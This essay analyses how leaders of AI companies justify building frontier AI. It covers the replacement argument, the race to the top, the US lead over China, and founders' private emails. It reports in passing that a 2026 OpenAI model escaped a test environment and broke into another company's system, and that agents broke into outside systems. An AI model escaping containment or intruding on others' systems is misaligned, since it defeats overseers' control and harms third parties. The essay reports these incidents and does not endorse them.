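Altman gave his fullest early explanation in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 OpenAI post. He wrote that AGI could do grievous harm, but its benefits were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. He wanted OpenAI to release increasingly powerful systems while the stakes were fairly low, so that people and governments had time to adapt. He also argued that safety and capability advance together, because "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models".

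Altman's argument did not require OpenAI to be first. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make the company change its plans, and he expected that AGI projects would need to slow down together at critical moments. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had made the stronger claim that it had to be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

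In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the writer Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil firm that keeps pumping while it promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future point. He asked whether even honest people in that position would be biased towards waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes. In 2026 OpenAI had something close to such proof when one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's system. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman considers this the company's biggest wake-up call, and that OpenAI has since paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. So Alexander was too pessimistic about whether evidence could change the company's behavior, though it took a serious accident.

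By 2026 Altman was putting more weight on the distribution of power. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the future is safer if no small group of companies, governments or individuals controls AI. They also took Altman's 2023 research argument further. They argued that alignment is so hard that researchers will need AI systems to work on it with them, so OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher. On this view, the difficulty of alignment is a reason to build the kind of system that could speed up AI development the most. In the same post, they called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

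In September Altman described a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one lab or country hold outsized power. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Taken at face value, this means a company can't justify rushing because a rival is doing so.

Worry about concentrated power is a reason to want several strong developers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should lead them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes a related point about the principles Altman published in April 2026. He offered a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people sharing it, and left out a market with many competing providers. Altman could reply that such a market needs challengers close to the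 frontier, but that would justify keeping OpenAI near the frontier rather than in the lead.

### Dario Amodei

In 2023 Anthropic defended its existence mainly by pointing to the needs of safety research. *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety lab had to work with large models even though this risked speeding up a dangerous technology. Anthropic said it might have preferred slower progress but had to prepare for the future it expected. It also admitted that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress, not its reasons for developing AI.

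*The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, says that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". But researchers can have access without owning the technology. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, covering the training process as well as finished models. If that works, safety researchers will be able to study frontier models without working for a company that is competing to build them. Somebody still has to build the models, though, and a rival might not give outside researchers this access.

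Amodei's case for slowing down also weakens the research argument for building stronger models quickly. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls today's "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If researchers still have that much to learn from current models, they have less need of the next one. Amodei draws much the same conclusion, since he wants an extra year or two to study systems like the current ones.

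Anthropic has also made the replacement argument directly. The company calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted the passage to attack it. The commenter thought the greater danger was that rich and powerful people would monopolise AI, which is close to Altman's worry.

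In November 2026 Amodei returned to the question of whether to work on AI at all. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On his view, a careful company can reduce the danger from its own models and, through the race to the top, from other developers' models too. This is a stronger argument than replacement alone, because the company can do some good even if it doesn't win.

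Amodei says explicitly that the "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in the same essay he says authoritarian states must not build AI first, which requires some democratic country to stay ahead. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

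### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, talks mostly about science. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and produced more systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every company and country agreed to one.

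In its strongest form, Hassabis's position is that as a scientist he would have chosen a slower route, but he can't choose it alone. This helps to explain why Google DeepMind sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it doesn't by itself justify the decision. His best example, AlphaFold, also weakens the case for racing, because it is a specialised system that DeepMind could build without the most capable general-purpose model. Hassabis could answer that curing most diseases will take a much more general system, and that Google's competition with other labs pays for the research.

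### Elon Musk

Musk has argued both for pausing AI development and for starting a new lab. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that same month he incorporated the company that became xAI. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would offer a "third option" to Google and OpenAI. He said Google's co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough, and that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct instead of truthful.

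Musk also argued on technical grounds that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. If he is right, the world has a lot to gain from xAI's approach. But xAI could test the idea on models some way behind the frontier, and would need to lead only if other labs refused to adopt it.

Musk gave a simpler reason in June 2025. He told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup investor, that he had put off working on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather participate than watch. This reasoning relies only on the premise that someone will build the technology, so it would justify joining almost any race, including one where the newcomer makes things worse.

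### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

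Sutskever hoped that selling nothing before superintelligence would shield his company from commercial pressure, but this also means it can't show customers a safer product in the meantime. His plan seems to depend more than any other leader's on building superintelligence first, or at least before a rival's system determines the outcome.

Sutskever softened the plan in November 2025, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Altman had argued much the same in 2023. Sutskever may simply have changed his mind after watching how people reacted to AI, though gradual releases would also help a company that needs revenue.

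### Which reasons require being first

| Reason | Who relies on it most | Position it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs strong models | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 | Access to strong models and, for some work, to their training |
| A leading company sets norms | Amodei | Near the front, with more influence from first place |
| A seat in policy debates | OpenAI in its charter | Near the front, or an independent reputation |
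| Displacing a worse rival | Anthropic, Musk and Sutskever | First if one winner decides the outcome, otherwise near the front |
| The benefits of AI | All five leaders | None, if others would deliver the same benefits |

The replacement argument is hard to reconcile with appeals to the benefits of AI. If someone else will build the technology anyway, patients will still get its cures, and a company that joins the race can take credit only for delivering them sooner or sharing them more fairly. Amodei avoids the inconsistency by treating lost benefits and authoritarian control as alternative outcomes.

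Governments do listen to frontier AI companies. CA23, an outspoken critic of Anthropic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But when Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified alongside him, and neither ran an AI company. Legislators may also listen to a company that wants weak rules. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators think both companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols.

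Another reason for staying at the frontier would require a company to be first. CA23 argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead to do alignment research. The plan's value depends on the size of that lead, which CA23 predicts will be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would be speeding up the whole field in return for a few weeks of careful work, unless its rivals paused too.

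### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei describes three ways for a careful company to improve its rivals. It can publish safety methods for them to use. It can adopt responsible practices that attract talented people, which pressures other companies to adopt the same practices. And it can publish detailed analyses of risk, so that the public can better oversee the whole industry.

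He gives the most detail about recruitment, where new hires tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says customers and journalists sometimes put similar pressure on rivals. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

This works only if rivals want the same people badly enough to change how they operate, which is plausible in a field with few top researchers. But a company that loses a candidate over safety can also offer more money, or announce a policy and not follow it. Amodei can see that rivals have become interested, but he can less easily see what they then do. He also chooses which cases to recall, and they support the strategy he has followed for six years.

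The mechanism requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, which is easier near the front but doesn't obviously require first place. Amodei says in a footnote to the November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. Anthropic had put it more bluntly after the White House accord in September, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode, included the remark in a list of complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled this better. Amodei still maintained that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the careful company is at the frontier, but the second and third most advanced companies are also at the frontier.

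The case for first place therefore depends on how much extra influence it brings compared with how much it speeds up the field. In the worked example, a careful firm with a 60% chance of leading adds 10 percentage points to both firms' risks by speeding up the race, but takes five points off its rival's risk by setting an example, so the overall risk is 29%. If the firm settles for a close second place instead, its chance of leading falls to 40%, but it adds only six points to each firm's risk and takes three off its rival's. Its own risk is then 21% and its rival's is 33%, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 33%, or 28.2%, slightly lower than before. If it added seven points from second place, the overall risk would be 29.2%, and leading would be better. Amodei acknowledges this tension but has not published an estimate of either effect.

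### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Amodei's favourite example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits Anthropic to stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said the other companies had all followed within a few months.

The dates support part of this claim. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later and Google DeepMind eight months later, but Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to describe theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework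 days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline.

*Two Anthropics*, a blog post about the company, notes that the frameworks have similar structures but that the labs may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had also helped develop the idea and was recommending it to other labs. Anthropic's example probably made the policies arrive sooner and look more alike, but it is much harder to say whether they would have appeared without it. CA23 concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which carries some weight because it comes from a critic.

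If Anthropic's example did matter here, it mattered while the company was behind OpenAI. That supports Amodei's footnote better than it supports the remark about second place.

Amodei also says that other companies have adopted parts of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Anthropic described the method in December 2022, but three months earlier DeepMind had described a chatbot trained to follow written rules. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic also follows its rivals when they "do something great".

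Embedded evaluators may turn out to be a better test. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and within days Altman said OpenAI was excited by the idea of independent auditors. By the end of the month six companies had signed the White House accord, which Amodei says recommends similar steps across the industry. The sequence looks like a race to the top, but it could also be a response to OpenAI's accident that summer, which had given every lab a reason to invite outsiders in. Altman had already written in 2023 that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, so he did not get the idea from Anthropic, though competition may have pushed him to act on it.

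### When the rival changed but the conclusion did not

Several leaders have changed whom they say they need to stay ahead of. Amodei left OpenAI over its handling of safety, but by early 2025 he was telling the Council that he was also worried by DeepSeek, the first Chinese company to match American labs' engineering innovations. By late 2026 he was saying that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI. Musk's rival was Google in 2015, and by 2023 OpenAI was a rival too. Sutskever helped found OpenAI as a trustworthy alternative to commercial labs, then founded another company for a similar reason.

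In each case the leader concluded that his own organisation should build AI. One would expect this if the leaders had already decided to build it and were looking for a reason, but also if the danger now came from different developers. DeepSeek did not exist when Amodei left OpenAI, and OpenAI had become much more commercial by the time Musk founded xAI. Someone who sincerely feared careless developers would name whichever one had most recently become a serious competitor.

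The fault Altman alleges in rivals has changed. In 2023 he warned about an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. In February 2026, during a quarrel over advertising, he called Anthropic an "authoritarian company" that wanted to control how people use AI. In TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*, he complains of people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", a view TechRadar contrasts with Amodei's. In most versions of the replacement argument, the rival would be too careless, but here the rival's caution is part of the problem. If OpenAI should lead both because some competitors take too many risks and because others take too few, no competitor could easily persuade it to step aside.

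This also has an innocent explanation. A person can consistently fear both reckless developers and controlling ones. Altman had already argued in 2023 for wide access to AI and decentralised power, so he didn't invent the theme to use against Anthropic.

The leaders could make their position easier to test by saying in advance what a rival would have to do for them to leave the frontier. Amodei's condition for stopping is losing faith that AI can be built safely. That condition concerns only the technology, so Anthropic could meet it and keep building even if every competitor became as careful as Anthropic.

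## From one company's lead to a democratic nation's lead

When AI leaders name China as the danger instead of a rival company, their argument changes from "our company should stay in front" to "a democracy should stay in front", which is easier to defend before a legislature. But the United States can stay ahead of China even if one American company loses its lead. Suppose the best American lab is eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab and one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If the leading lab stopped training new models tomorrow, the country would still be seven months ahead.

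### Four versions of the claim

In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, with no third option. He called for better security at AI labs, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports, and new international norms. These measures might well help the United States to lead, and none of them requires OpenAI to lead the industry. However, OpenAI badly needed more data centres itself.

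OpenAI drew a more specific conclusion in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, and asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. A state law can slow American AI companies as a group, because it binds Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI when they do business in that state. But OpenAI's argument also had to show that such laws would delay the country by months rather than days.

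Amodei was making the China argument before DeepSeek became famous. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 6 January 2025, Amodei (2025) and a co-author wrote that the United States needed both strong export controls and active development to keep its advantage. DeepSeek released its R1 model two weeks later, so the timing is slight evidence against the suspicion that he took up the argument to fend off a new competitor.

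The next month, Jordan Schneider interviewed Amodei for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Amodei brought up a common objection to American safety laws, that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and called it "absolutely correct". But he didn't conclude that the country should do without such laws. His plan was to use export controls on advanced chips to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spend six months of it making American systems safe. He admitted that this might be futile. The plan requires an American lead but not an Anthropic lead, since Google could use those six months just as well.

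The fullest version of this argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It sets out two scenarios. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses near-frontier models for repression and cyberattacks. The good scenario has a small number of leading labs, all American, and would turn out just as well if Anthropic were not one of them.

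The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the narrower focus on China to 2021 and 2022, before any of these documents. In its account, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI became a worry about one authoritarian state, and policymakers began to treat support for American AI companies as part of the answer. So the companies did not invent the argument, although it suited them.

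### Why the link can hold

Amodei told Schneider in 2025 that three to five American firms could make frontier or near-frontier models. Losing one of five firms sets a country back more than losing one of fifty, especially if the lost firm's researchers leave the field or its data centres stand idle. The firms also learn from one another's published work, so the remaining ones might slow down a little too.

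The link is strongest when the question is a domestic law. If one company exits, the country's lead shrinks only by that company's margin over the next American company, but a law that halts all of them at once could eliminate the whole lead. In the interview, Amodei contrasted companies with countries. A single law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and each then knows that the others are following it, but nothing comparable binds the United States and China, whose relations he described as a kind of anarchy.

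Anthropic also offers some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful, whereas company leaders rarely offer such evidence about their American rivals. Of 13 top Chinese labs, only three had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese labs also often release models as open weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This evidence mostly concerns misuse by customers. It is less informative about whether a Chinese lab would lose control of its own system, and in 2026 the best-documented cases of agents breaking into outside systems involved American models.

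A close race may make safety laws less likely, because governments fear falling behind. Anthropic gives this as a reason to want a long lead. The point is reasonable, but a company that tells lawmakers the race is close adds to that fear.

A company can misuse these two arguments together. It can refuse to slow down alone because an American rival would take its place, then oppose a law that binds its American rivals because China would take theirs. That leaves only a worldwide agreement, which the company can call unrealistic. OpenAI's 2025 submission came close to this by treating state laws as a threat to the national lead. Amodei's position in late 2026 does not, because he wants a domestic law and says how far it can go.

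### How far a democracy can slow down

Amodei argues in his September essay, as reported in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, he says, the Chinese projects would pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and be able to dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

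That makes the length of the lead a central number in the debate. Several groups have tried to measure it.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese open-weight model on a suite of benchmarks. Another estimate comes from a forum discussion, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), in which Abu Baker argued that American labs could slow down for a month or so without risking the lead. A commenter called StanislavKrym replied with scores from an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives his estimate as a range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

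| Source | Date | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker | October 2026 | An American model first beat Kimi K3.1 Pro's index score on 23 April; Kimi came out on 23 October | 6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Wang's own assessment | 6 to 9 months |

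The best current estimate of the American lead in publicly available models is therefore six to nine months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites lower assessments of three to six months, and quotes a security specialist who warns that China has models it has not released. American labs also have unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on which skill is measured. Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall difference in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A month later, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the leading Chinese model scored 32.2%, against an average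 of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The cyber scores would reassure a lawmaker who fears Chinese cyberattacks, but one who fears losing customers to cheap Chinese models would worry more about the small overall gap.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, close to the sevenfold advantage that Wang gives. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and considers the lead in computing power the more important one. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times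 as fast from the same starting point. If so, the United States could let China narrow the gap, then use part of its computing power to hold its position and the rest for safety and security.

Suppose American labs lead China by eight months, and China keeps advancing at the American labs' current speed. If the American labs stop completely, China catches up after eight months. If they go at half speed, China catches up after 16 months, by which time the American labs are eight months behind their original schedule. Either way, they can delay their work by no more than the length of their lead without falling behind China.

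By Amodei's own rule, a lead of six to nine months is too short for the extra year or two of study he wants. He therefore needs either a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, and he asks for both, since he wants the United States to hold firm on export controls while seeking coordination with China. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper happen to match the year or two he wants.

The law he outlined in November would impose a 60-to-90-day waiting period on new models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would cause a median delay of about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These projections are very uncertain, but both delays are shorter than the current lead, even if China does nothing in return. Anyone who opposes the law because of China therefore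 has to explain why the lead is shorter than estimated or the delay longer.

The limit also assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's, which Anthropic's own paper gives reason to doubt. It attributes the closeness of Chinese labs partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and says that they also use American models to speed up their research. If that is right, slower American releases would slow China as well. If American labs dropped to half speed and Chinese labs dropped to three quarters as a result, an eight-month lead would last 32 months, and American labs could fall 16 months behind their original schedule before China caught up.

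*America First*, a blog post on the AI race, raises this possibility but admits that it is speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models could already do. Anthropic can observe distillation unusually well from its own servers and could help supply that figure. It has used the evidence to argue for tighter controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company did so again in July, saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly.

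### When company and country want different things

A company that cares about the national lead should sometimes support policies that hurt its own business. Chip export controls are a poor test of this for Anthropic because they mainly hurt its Chinese competitors, and domestic safety rules are a better one. The 2028 paper recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and help with exporting American AI. All three would benefit Anthropic commercially, and none is a domestic safety rule, although the paper warns that a close race will make companies cut corners on safety.

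Read alone, the May paper looks like a wish list because it omits the domestic rules Anthropic had also been pressing for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei said that the company had campaigned for transparency laws and export controls together, and that these were no longer enough. The omission reflects the May paper's audience more than Anthropic's beliefs. Anthropic wrote it for an administration that liked export promotion and disliked regulation, and left out the half of its programme that would burden American companies.

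Anthropic has given up some revenue for the sake of the national argument. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, said in Senate testimony that in September 2025 it stopped selling to businesses anywhere in the world with majority Chinese owners, and that it was the only frontier developer to have done so. Rivals were still free to sell to those businesses.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest and hold the opposite view. Schneider asked Amodei about Nvidia's argument that every chip America refuses to sell creates demand for China's Huawei. Amodei replied that this is probably right over 10 to 15 years, but that the years up to 2030 matter most. His answer is coherent, but each company's view of the national interest favors its own sales, and at least one of them must be wrong.

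The Persian Gulf is a harder case for the labs. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre complex in the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic decided in 2025 to seek Gulf investment, which Amodei defended in a memo to staff. The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* lists undemocratic countries that host large data centres among the possible sources of AI-enabled tyranny. The usual defence is that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China or invest in a competitor. This may be true, and passive investors do not control a company's models. But the companies accepted a risk to the democratic lead to protect their own, and used the replacement argument to connect the two leads.

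In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Anthropic nevertheless remains closely involved in bringing AI into the US government. Refusing such a powerful customer is hard to explain if Anthropic's talk of democracy was only a way to win official favour. The refusal also means that Anthropic wants both the strongest AI for the American government and a say in how that elected government uses it, and voters cannot remove the people at the company who exercise that say.

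### Replies to the China argument

Some critics accept that China is a rival but doubt that a lead in models matters so much. Bauschard asks what the United States should lead in, since a better model does not supply the factories, minerals and trained soldiers that a drone fleet needs. The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a few months' advantage may never reach the battlefield. Anthropic argues, however, that a state could deploy a new capability in cyberattack or autonomous targeting within weeks. Such rapid deployment is more plausible for software than for drones. *2028* gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it.

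A very long lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. China could see the lead that Anthropic calls breathing room as a reason to act before it loses the chance. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a country that is authoritarian at home is not necessarily a threat to others. That is true, but Amodei's fear of military domination does not depend only on how China treats its citizens.

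In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that leads in AI vanish within months, so a country that gives up regulation gets a brief advantage in exchange for a lasting weakness. Its rival does the same, leaving both more exposed to disinformation, to bioweapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems nobody can control. Since his essay appeared, the American lead has proved more durable than he implied. Chinese labs match each American model within a year, but by then American labs have built better ones. His argument about insecurity doesn't depend on the lead vanishing, though, because an American model that helps a terrorist is dangerous to Americans however far behind China is.

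Abiri thinks the belief survives because it serves technology companies, which prefer freedom to accountability. This explanation fits OpenAI's 2025 submission better than it fits the companies' late-2026 requests for limits.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes the opposite view, that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Amodei has endorsed Bessent's warning about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent's claim about China is plausible if the United States pauses without asking for anything. Beijing dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". But AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) proposes seeking Chinese restraint in return, and nobody knows how Beijing would answer a serious offer. Leicht and Singer suspect that Beijing's position reflects geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own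 models. Amodei noted in November that the White House had already taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, would start with the offer. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It thinks the United States should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. The group shares Amodei's fear of losing to China, but would act on it only as a fallback. Much of their disagreement about China comes from different views of how hard alignment is. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, more than any realistic American lead can cover, while Amodei seems to think that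 a year or two would reduce the risk greatly.

The plan's obvious weakness is that China could stall. A pause uses up the lead from its first day, and arms control talks often last longer than six to nine months. Defenders can answer that America's computing power would let it recover lost ground, and that a lead is worth little if spies can take it, since racing ahead would then mainly produce better models to steal. Parrack argues that AI labs are not on course to protect their models against a determined state, so China could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing one.

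A democratic nation's lead doesn't determine who within that nation would hold the power it brings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, after discussing China and other governments, Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". They control large data centres, understand the models best and can influence huge numbers of users. The public doesn't elect their leaders, even in a democracy. On Amodei's own account, then, a law that lets an elected government inspect American labs and block their releases serves part of the lead's purpose, even if it shortens the lead by a few months.

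## What private emails, memos and court testimony show

OpenAI's founders worried early on that the people who run an AI company might gain too much power. In 2017 they argued about it in private while deciding which of them would control OpenAI. Much of what they wrote is now public because Elon Musk sued the company. Reporters have also obtained internal documents from Anthropic.

Private records can expose a pretext, but they hardly help distinguish motivated reasoning from fair judgment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader who weighed the evidence fairly and one who had talked himself into the replacement argument would each cite safety in a private email 90% of the time, while a cynic would do so 20% of the time. If an outsider who thinks the three equally likely reads an email that cites safety, the chance that its author is a cynic drops from 33% to 10%, but the other two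 possibilities remain equally likely, at 45% each.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, about six months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that Y Combinator, which he then ran, start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

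This is the replacement argument with two premises missing, because Altman did not explain why Google would be less careful or ask whether another lab would speed up the race. But he added that the project would obviously comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it, so at this stage he wasn't using the argument to oppose regulation, even in private. A month later he advised waiting until the lab was under way before releasing a letter on regulation.

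Altman also anticipated the conflict of interest. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a June 2015 email in which he proposed that the researchers' financial upside be "uncorrelated to what they build". In the same email, he named himself as one of five people who would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world.

Musk's fear of Google DeepMind looks genuine. In February 2016, while approving higher salaries for recruits, he told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". That April, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive for a scarce supercomputer, he wrote that OpenAI aimed to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". The request gave him a reason to sound high-minded, but he had evidently considered that OpenAI might make things worse.

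The founders were less frank about openness. They were praising open-source AI in interviews when Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk in January 2016 that their approach was "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker, in which he said that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology but didn't mention recruitment.

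### Control and money

By mid-2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. On 21 July Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans. He commented that China would do whatever it took to obtain their work, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed and proposed adding a for-profit from 2018. But eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that he, Sutskever and Musk already doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure. Their doubts therefore didn't start with China, though it may have been a good reason for the change.

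The founders then negotiated over who would own the new company. One draft gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, but that the deal could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they didn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

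They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not pressed the question of who would control AGI.

This is the closest these records come to showing motivated reasoning directly. Two people who seem to have believed in the mission were about to make a final commitment when they realised that money had kept them from asking an awkward question. But their confession is about who should run OpenAI, and they did not ask whether another lab made the world safer.

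Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, agreed and pointed out that a lab that publishes its research but can't seriously compete "might in fact be making things worse", because Google can copy the results. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow" rather than stop, and thought the combination could greatly increase Tesla's value.

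Musk called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google. Around the time he left OpenAI's board in February, he told his aide Shivon Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Taking staff from an existing counterweight to Google would be odd unless he thought OpenAI was hopeless, and he probably did. That December he gave it a 0% chance of mattering without dramatic changes. He was badly wrong, and the alternative he preferred was a company he already ran.

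Zilis told Musk that slowing Hassabis down was the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully.

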